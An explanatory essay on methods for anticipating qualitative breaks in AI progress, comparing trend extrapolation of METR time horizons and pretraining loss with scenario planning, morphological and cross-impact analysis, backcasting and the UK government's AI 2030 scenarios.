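# Scenario Planning and Agent-Based Modelling as Ways to Anticipate Qualitative Breaks in AI Development

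## What a qualitative break is, and what the three methods do

Scenario planning and agent-based modelling are methods for thinking about futures that differ from the past. In scenario planning, a group writes several contrasting accounts of what might happen and tests its decisions against each. In agent-based modelling, researchers simulate many individual actors, such as companies or voters, and observe the combined effects of their interactions. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) more often use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it.

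A fitted curve is a good guide as long as the process behind the measurements continues. When that process changes, the curve can mislead without showing any sign of the change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US policy research organisation RAND. They write that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity", so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They suggest that scenario planning, agent-based modelling and science fiction "may be especially useful for reasoning about qualitative breaks from trend".

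Sarma and colleagues make the suggestion in a few sentences of a long review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The only evidence they offer with it is that fiction writers described cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. A few correct predictions cannot show how often fiction gets the future right without a count of the inventions in novels that never arrived. For the other two methods, they cite no study and report no test, and they mention agent-based modelling once without defining it. Their claim is a reasonable conjecture, but testing it requires plain definitions of the methods and of a qualitative break.

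### The methods, with an example of each

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the figures. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart. To extrapolate, a forecaster takes a starting value h₀ and a doubling time d, and computes the horizon t months later:

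h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The best model on METR's list at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of about five hours. With the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, the formula gives about 18 hours for the end of 2026. With a doubling time of four months, which some of the later data suggested, it gives about 48 hours. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, but reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that within two months she found it much too conservative. The forecast depends on the doubling time d, which the method assumes will stay the same.

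A time horizon describes a program working on a set of tasks. A sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, firms and institutions that build, use and govern it. For a coding agent, the system includes the company that trains it, the programmers who give it work, the businesses that rent out the computers and the officials who may forbid its release.

A scenario describes one possible future of such a system and how it came about. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper on scenarios of the world's social and ecological future, adds that the description may use words, numbers or both, and must be plausible and internally consistent. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) notes that each scenario in a set rests on different assumptions. An AI company might write one scenario in which computing keeps getting cheaper and regulators do not intervene, and another in which an accident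 in 2028 leads several governments to require licences for large training runs. It would then ask whether a current decision, such as taking out a ten-year loan for a data centre, makes sense in both.

An agent-based model is a simulation in which individual actors follow rules and interact. For example, ten simulated AI companies might each check every quarter how far they are behind the leader, and cut their safety testing when the gap passes some limit. The industry's total testing results from these individual decisions. It may hold steady for years and then collapse, because one company's cut opens a gap that pushes the next company over its limit. An aggregate model has equations for totals and no individual actors, so the modeller would have to assume the shape of that decline from the start.

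### Changes of rate, mechanism and institutions

A qualitative break is a change in the process behind a trend, so that the old curve no longer describes what follows. *Global Discontinuity* similarly defines a discontinuity as a significant shift in a system's structure and dynamics, and excludes temporary disturbances after which the system returns to its old path. By this standard, even a severe six-month chip shortage is not a break if progress then returns to where it would have been.

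The least drastic break is a change of rate, in which the same process runs faster or slower. For example, companies might keep training models in the same way but spend twice as much on computing, or investors might lose patience and cut funding. The old curve no longer predicts accurately, but a forecaster can fit a new one of the same form to fresh measurements.

In a change of mechanism, a different process takes over. For example, AI systems might begin to do much of AI research, creating a feedback loop where each improvement would speed up the search for the next. A new training method can also replace an old one, as happened in 2024 with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer.

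A change of institutions alters the rules and agreements under which people build and release AI, as when a government restricts releases or rival companies agree to slow down. The technology itself may not change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI. It argues that these scenarios extend technical, social and economic trends and take today's attitudes for granted, although social mechanisms can redirect a path that looks gradual.

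Some notation shows why the distinction matters for forecasting. Let x be the logarithm of the time horizon. Steady exponential growth means dx/dt = g, where g is a constant. A change of rate replaces g with a different constant. If AI does the research, g grows with x. If a ministry can forbid the next training run, g depends on what ministers decide, and past values of x are of little use in predicting those decisions.

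Some trends are partly institutions because they depend in part on shared expectations, which people can abandon. Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, began as an observation and became a target. Sarma and colleagues recount that the semiconductor industry built its planning around it, and that companies feared falling behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

It also matters which curve breaks. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. A licensing law, for example, could stop public releases at once while the models inside companies went on improving, which would be a sharp break in deployment but not in capability.

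### Hard cases

A capability can improve smoothly while its usefulness rises suddenly. If a job has ten steps and one error spoils the result, an AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job correctly about 35% of the time, assuming errors are independent. At 99% a step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Somewhere in between, an employer finds it cheaper to hand over the job than to keep a person on it, and adoption can jump even though the reliability of each step has risen only gradually. *Critical and strategic factors for scenario development and discontinuity tracing* uses the term "hidden discontinuity" for developments that grow out of gradual processes or out of several unspectacular trends together. In this example, the capability trend has not broken, but the adoption trend has, because employers have changed how they get the job done. A break in one trend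 also doesn't guarantee a break in the next. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted difficult benchmarks without any single milestone changing policy dramatically.

The same arithmetic can produce a jump that exists only in a test score. If a benchmark gives credit for a ten-part answer only when every part is right, steady progress on the parts will look like a sudden leap. Sarma and colleagues cite 2023 work by Rylan Schaeffer and others, who argued that the "emergent abilities" of language models, which seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, may be artefacts of this kind of scoring. When researchers instead measure the probability a model assigns to the right answer, the improvement looks smooth. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of a new process inside the model, though it may still matter in practice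 if customers also need every part to be right.

Scoring choices can distort a model's measured time horizon while barely changing the trend across models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A change in slope is therefore better evidence of a break than one model's surprising score. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the check does not account for.

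A steeper exponential is the hardest case to classify, because it could be a change of rate or a sign of a new mechanism. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. That looks like a change of mechanism, but several other accelerating curves also did well on any single measure. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models most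 easily because a computer can check the answers.

Whether anyone reports a break can also depend on a conventional threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places scores from many tests on one scale and finds a bend in April 2024, where the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. The new slope is 1.95 times the old one, just below the paper's threshold of 2 for an acceleration.

The data points also don't show which process produced them. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's figures with S-shaped curves, one for the basic models and one for reasoning. On this account, progress will soon level off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, while METR's exponential keeps climbing. Progress had not levelled off by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are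 improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast. That counts against the forecast but doesn't identify the process, because a series of breakthroughs, each with its own S-curve, can look like one exponential.

Evidence of a new mechanism therefore has to come partly from outside the curve, from how developers train their models and from who or what does the research. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 looking for such evidence at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D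 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### Imagining a break, estimating its probability and dating it

"Anticipating" a break can mean imagining it, estimating how likely it is, or predicting when it will come. A method can be good for one of these tasks and bad for the others.

Imagining a break means describing how it could happen in enough detail for people to prepare. Scenario planners aim mainly at this, and many decline to go further. *Global Discontinuity* holds that rich scenario work avoids assigning probabilities. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, defends using plausibility instead of probability. The paper draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if an event occurred. Several incompatible futures can all be unsurprising, whereas their probabilities cannot add up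 to more than one.

However, people can write scenarios without imagining breaks. *Global Discontinuity* finds a bias towards continuity in most global scenario work. For example, the emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel produced in the early 2000s explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" cases. The paper attributes the bias partly to the need for consensus among governments and the convenience of models whose equations continue smoothly from the past. This is a problem for RAND's conjecture, because a group can follow the method and still produce variations on a trend.

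Detail can make a scenario easier to believe while making it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given those before it, the whole sequence has a probability of about 11%. Sarma and colleagues report a version of this objection from sceptics, along with the reply that a detailed scenario forces critics to identify the step they doubt. That is a good defence of scenarios as an aid to imagination, but it doesn't make them more likely to come true. Agent-based models produce frequencies, such as a collapse in 30 runs out of 100, but these are real-world probabilities only as far as the modeller's rules and starting values are right.

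Trend extrapolation is most useful for predicting dates. Rearranged, the formula above gives the time needed to reach any chosen horizon. Going from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the old rate and 12 at a four-month doubling time. Extrapolation can therefore predict when a smooth curve will cross a threshold, provided someone has worked out where the threshold is and no break comes first.

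Readers easily mistake a vivid scenario for a dated forecast. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and rapidly improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in it that the story roughly follows the course its authors thought most likely (their mode), while their median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. The mode and median differ whenever a forecaster thinks a long delay is possible.

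It can be hard to tell when a break happened, even afterwards. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data and nearly four months of hindsight. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

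How much each task matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. A well-imagined break may be enough to justify a cheap precaution. A government considering an expensive and unpopular measure, such as a halt to large training runs, also needs some idea of the odds and the timing. Trend extrapolation, scenario planning and agent-based modelling must each be judged on all three tasks separately.

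## How well trend extrapolation has anticipated change

Trend extrapolation takes little work and produces a number and a date that are easy to check afterwards. Scenario planning and agent-based modelling take far more work, so they should have to do better than a fitted curve on at least one of three tasks: imagining a break, estimating its probability or dating it.

### The error of an extended exponential

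The costs of many technologies fall exponentially, each at its own rate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used historical data on 53 technologies to estimate the likely error in cost forecasts. The paper treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm falls by an average amount (the drift), plus or minus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting level. The paper tested this model by hindcasting, making forecasts from past dates with only the data available then and comparing them with actual costs. One formula for the spread of errors worked well across the technologies and forecast periods.

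The error has two causes. Shocks pile up over time, and the forecaster has to estimate the drift from a limited record. In the simple case where the shocks are independent, with standard deviation σ, and the record covers m years, the typical error in the logarithm of cost τ years ahead is

σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope. If a cost usually deviates from its trend by about 10% a year and the forecaster has five years of data, the typical error is about 11% one year ahead. It grows to a factor of 1.4 after five years, 1.7 after ten and 2.7 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond's own model allows successive shocks to be correlated, which makes long forecasts even less certain.

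Error in the estimated slope adds more to forecast error than random shocks do once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. AI forecasters run into this problem quickly. If they fit only the last two years to capture a recent acceleration, they get a poor estimate of the slope. A ten-year fit gives a steadier estimate, but it may describe a process that has ended. Forecasters can't use the formula to choose between the two, because it assumes that the underlying slope never changes and so makes no allowance for a qualitative break.

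### How often technologies jump

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for large breaks in 37 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the span of suspension bridges and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If the longest ships had been growing by a metre a year, for example, a ship 50 metres longer than the trend predicted would be a 50-year discontinuity.

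Ten events clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at its earlier rate, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

About a third of the trends contained at least one century-sized jump. That share is much too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends where people suspected a jump. If its 37 trends were the most likely candidates among 400, and none of the others jumped, the true share would be 3%. Nobody knows how many trends the 37 were really drawn from, so the study gives an upper limit on the rate but not a good estimate of it. It does show that very large jumps happen, and a forecaster extending the old curve would have missed all ten.

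### The time horizon from March 2025 to November 2026

METR's time horizon is a good test case for trend extrapolation in AI because METR published a growth rate before the outcome was known. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each AI system, it then fits a logistic curve that relates task length to the probability that the system completes the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

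In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the longest horizon kept doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would reach about 7 hours by November 2026, after 2.9 doublings. But Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

The old curve would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, so progress was about 13 months ahead of it. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a discontinuity of about one year, spread over many models, and is far too small for its list of discontinuities. The measure detects sudden jumps well but changes in slope poorly. The 13 months would still matter a great deal to a ministry that had scheduled its safety rules for the end of 2027.

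The comparison has a weakness, because METR changed the tasks in between. The November update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Changing the tasks had already shifted the results in an earlier revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for which METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

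Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Extrapolating back from 27 hours at that rate gives about 35 minutes for March 2025, when METR had measured an hour. Growth may have been slower in 2025, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. If the new tasks are harder, 27 hours understates the progress since 2025, and the old curve's forecast was further off than it seems.

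Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain some of the rapid growth before 2025, but not the growth from 1 hour to 27 hours, a range in which longer tasks are steadily harder.

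### A new rate or a new mechanism?

The doubling time has shortened in stages. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI would produce a gradual shortening, but a series of new training methods could too.

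In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a twofold speed-up to AI assistance. This is evidence for the feedback loop, at least since October 2025. The estimate is loose, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as 1.3 to 3 times.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of notes begun that year and continued since, by looking at each company's models separately on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could come from adopting large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. The combined curve for the best models hides this because it follows whichever company is ahead.

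The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its new slope should stay roughly constant until someone finds another method. If AI assistance is driving progress, the slope should keep rising unless something else holds research back. Another year of data would help tell the explanations apart, but a company or government may have to decide before then.

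Even the 2024 break had no single clear cause. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers began training models more heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), letting them write out their reasoning, and using more computation for each answer.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second series broke more sharply. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

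In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A model that gave correct tokens a 50% chance would reach 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% at the new one.

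Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. These laws relate loss L to the computing C that a developer spends on training:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the removable part shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. If the removable part is 0.50 and shrinks by 10% a year, loss falls by 0.050, then 0.045, then 0.041. A forecaster who trusted either the straight line or the scaling law in January 2026 would have missed the change that followed, to a rate that brings as much improvement in nine months as the old rate would in five years.

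The simplest explanation is a backlog of unapplied research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. If this is right, the flat period was the anomaly, and the steep drop in loss that followed should slow once the backlog is used up. The scaling law could still hold, since it relates loss to compute and OpenAI had not been increasing compute by much.

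Measurement could explain some of the bend. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the figures may not be adjusted for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, and a tokenization change made in 2024 is unlikely to explain a bend in 2026.

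Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The loss curve therefore did not show the arrival of reasoning models, the clearest break in the capability data. In 2026, by contrast, loss bent sharply while two general capability indices stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A forecaster who followed only one of these series would have missed one of the two breaks.

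### How forecasters did

People who forecast AI usually extend a trend line and then adjust it for what they know or believe. Two reviews show whether these adjustments helped.

The AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

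| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
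| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores were good, except on Cybench. Epoch AI read the forecasters' few dozen explanations and found that some had not extrapolated Cybench scores but had argued that the test was hard. Others had expected companies to keep high scores quiet for fear of scrutiny.

The forecasts were most inaccurate for revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure; the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which would give at most $19 billion after one year from the correct start. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so extrapolating from the correct figure would still have produced a forecast that was much too low.

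Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, covered a longer period in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected METR's stricter time horizon, for 80% success, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

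Todd's own forecasts were also low. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions, but models reached 94% by September. The AI Digest's respondents had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than the rest, so enthusiasm about AI doesn't explain the group's accuracy.

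### The case for trusting the curve

Todd's explanation of his errors is the best argument for extrapolation. In early 2025 he could see that a faster trend had begun in 2024, but he didn't know whether it would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the faster and slower trends, and progress continued at the faster rate. Much of the error attributed to trend lines therefore came from people forecasting below the most recent trend. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which extrapolating the recent trend would also have missed.

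Greenblatt's forecast was wrong in the other direction. He had thought it plausible that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. Extrapolating the existing trend was more accurate than his forecast, which relied on a specific mechanism he had imagined in detail.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, a median of 24 hours with a range of 15 to 40, also looks better now than it did in March. The median was a little above the old seven-month trend. Cotra had lost confidence in the forecast after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, although that estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her median, but it comes from the new tasks. The old trend with a modest upward adjustment did well over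 ten months, while the same trend without the adjustment was wrong by a factor of four over 20 months.

This record covers a short and unusual period in which almost every measure of AI rose quickly. Because the measures tend to rise together, ten cases of progress exceeding a forecast provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would. Anyone who extrapolated the steepest available trend would have scored well, but this method would give no warning of a plateau.

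### From a score to its consequences

Forecasters were worst at predicting what a higher score would make possible. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. He could not have measured that gap from past results.

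The opposite mistake is to assume that test results carry over to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. METR found a similar weakness in tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A company planning its staffing from the time-horizon chart could therefore predict the date of the next doubling correctly and still badly misjudge how much work it can hand over to AI.

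## How a set of scenarios is built

Forecasters who extended trends predicted many AI test scores fairly well but misjudged their consequences. Scenario planners can instead start with a situation that would matter to a decision, such as half of a country's accountants losing their jobs, and ask what could cause it.

Herman Kahn worked this way as a nuclear strategist at RAND, with no earlier war between two nuclear powers to extrapolate from. He became known to the public through *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and had left RAND by 1962 to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*. Businesses such as the oil company Shell later adapted the method.

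In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. He expected scenarios to weaken what he called "carry-over" thinking, in which people picture the future as much like the present even when they know it can't be. Scenarios also force an analyst to work out details, and they can serve as invented case histories where real ones are scarce. But Kahn warned that they may do "little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on", so a group's choice of which futures to describe matters as much as how well it describes them.

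### Two axes and four futures

The two-axis matrix produces four scenarios from two uncertainties. *The Futures Toolkit*, the Government Office for Science's manual for British policymakers, describes it as an exercise for a group of at least eight people. They list the forces changing their field and chart each one by how much it matters and how certain its outcome is. The group should act now on important forces whose outcomes are certain. Important forces with uncertain outcomes are called critical uncertainties, and the manual recommends starting with at least ten of them.

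The group then describes each critical uncertainty as a line between two opposite outcomes and sorts the lines into two clusters. These become two axes, which cross to form four quadrants. Participants describe life in each quadrant, give it a name that doesn't reveal which future they prefer, and write it up.

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, used this technique to study how the country might reach net zero emissions by 2050. One axis ran from low to high economic growth and technical progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The four futures included a "Slow Lane Society" and an "Atomised Society".

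Reducing ten uncertainties to two axes groups together things that could vary independently. The growth axis in the net zero study covered both national productivity and the price of low-carbon transport, so no quadrant describes a future in which such transport becomes cheap in a stagnant economy. The manual also advises choosing independent axes, because two axes that move together produce similar scenarios or unlikely ones. Independent axes are hard to find for AI. For example, the office expects more capable systems to concentrate development in fewer companies and make international cooperation harder.

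### Listing every combination

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis, which can handle more than two uncertainties. Planners list every combination of outcomes and then remove the incoherent ones, a step that Ritchey (2015) calls cross-consistency assessment in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. In the simplest version, planners compare outcomes two at a time and delete every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

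Comparing pairs of outcomes saves work when there are many uncertainties. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations and 40 pairs to judge, while nine give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. However, each rejected pair removes a quarter of all the combinations, so with nine uncertainties, one mistaken rejection can remove 128 possible futures.

The Government Office for Science used this technique for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It built the scenarios quickly in 2023, in time for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, with advice from more than 70 experts. It identified 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, these were AI systems that only respond to requests under human oversight,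 and an early form of AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals.

Consistency tests reduced the 32 combinations to 13. The experts then voted, and the office chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. It brought back intermediate outcomes only at this stage, when it scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

The vote therefore removed eight futures that had passed the tests for coherence. Voting favours futures that many experts find interesting, so a break that only three people out of 70 take seriously has little chance of being selected. The office also excluded futures in which the UK government takes new action, so that departments could use the scenarios to test their own policies. It excluded largely favourable futures too, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would take government action.

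### How one event changes the odds of another

In the simplest form of morphological analysis, two outcomes are either compatible or not. Cross-impact analysis asks how much one event changes the probability of another. Suppose event A is the automation of most AI research by 2030, and event B is a government takeover of a leading AI company by the same date. An expert gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.2, but thinks that B would have a probability of 0.4 if A happened. These figures are invented for illustration. The probability of both events is

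P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

A planner who assumed the two breaks were independent would put the chance of facing both at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is half the correct figure.

The expert's three figures also determine the probabilities of the other combinations: 0.18 for A alone, 0.08 for B alone, and 0.62 for neither. Someone who learns only that a government has taken over a company should raise the probability of automated research from 0.3 to 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. The same arithmetic can reveal contradictions. If the expert had put P(B given A) at 0.8, the probability of both events would be 0.24, which is impossible because B's total probability is only 0.2.

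According to the Millennium Project's *Futures Research Methodology*, Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward programmed a version for many events in 1968. They rated the effect of each event on every other event from −10 to +10. The program picked an event at random, decided by chance whether it happened, adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events and moved on to the next. It repeated this process many times and counted the results. A planner can use such a program to look for indirect routes, since the easiest way to make an event more likely may be to promote another event that leads to it.

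The program has to adjust probabilities both when an event happens and when it does not. If it raises B's probability to 0.4 when A happens but leaves it at 0.2 when A does not, B will occur in 26% of the runs where the program decides A first, although the expert said 20%. To keep B's overall probability at 20%, the program must lower it to about 0.11 when A does not happen.

The larger difficulty is that cross-impact analysis relies on many guesses, all about events that have never happened. For nine events, experts must supply nine probabilities and 36 judgements about pairs. But nine events can combine in 512 ways, and giving the probability of every combination takes 511 numbers, so the analyst has to make further assumptions. The method is a good check on whether an expert's beliefs are consistent, but it can't show that they are right.

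### Working back from a chosen future

Backcasting starts from a future that a group wants and works backwards to the present. Participants compare that future with today, ask what must have happened just before it, then before that, and place the events on a timeline.

Suppose a government wants international inspectors to be checking large training runs by January 2030. The inspectorate needs staff and access to data centres. Before it can get either, countries must sign an agreement, and before they negotiate one, somebody must find a way to check a training run without exposing trade secrets. If negotiation takes two years and recruitment takes 18 months, the checking method must be ready by July 2026. A group doing this exercise in December 2026 would already be late, and would have to shorten a step or move the date.

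The Government Office for Science then has participants mark each event as within their control, partly within it or outside it. For example, the UK could pay for research on verification methods, but it could not sign an agreement on behalf of the United States or China. For events outside their control, participants ask who controls them and how to influence those people.

Backcasting suits institutional changes, which people make deliberately. It provides no evidence that the chosen future is likely. A neat chain of steps can even make a distant goal look easier to reach than it is, especially if participants never estimate each step's chance of success.

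### The 2026 revision

By 2026 the Government Office for Science needed to rewrite its first set of AI scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, uses six uncertainties because it now separates the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. Each uncertainty again has a scale from 1 to 5. Progress in AI capability slows in two of the five scenarios, continues in two and accelerates rapidly in one.

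| 2026 scenario | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation | Closest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
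| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

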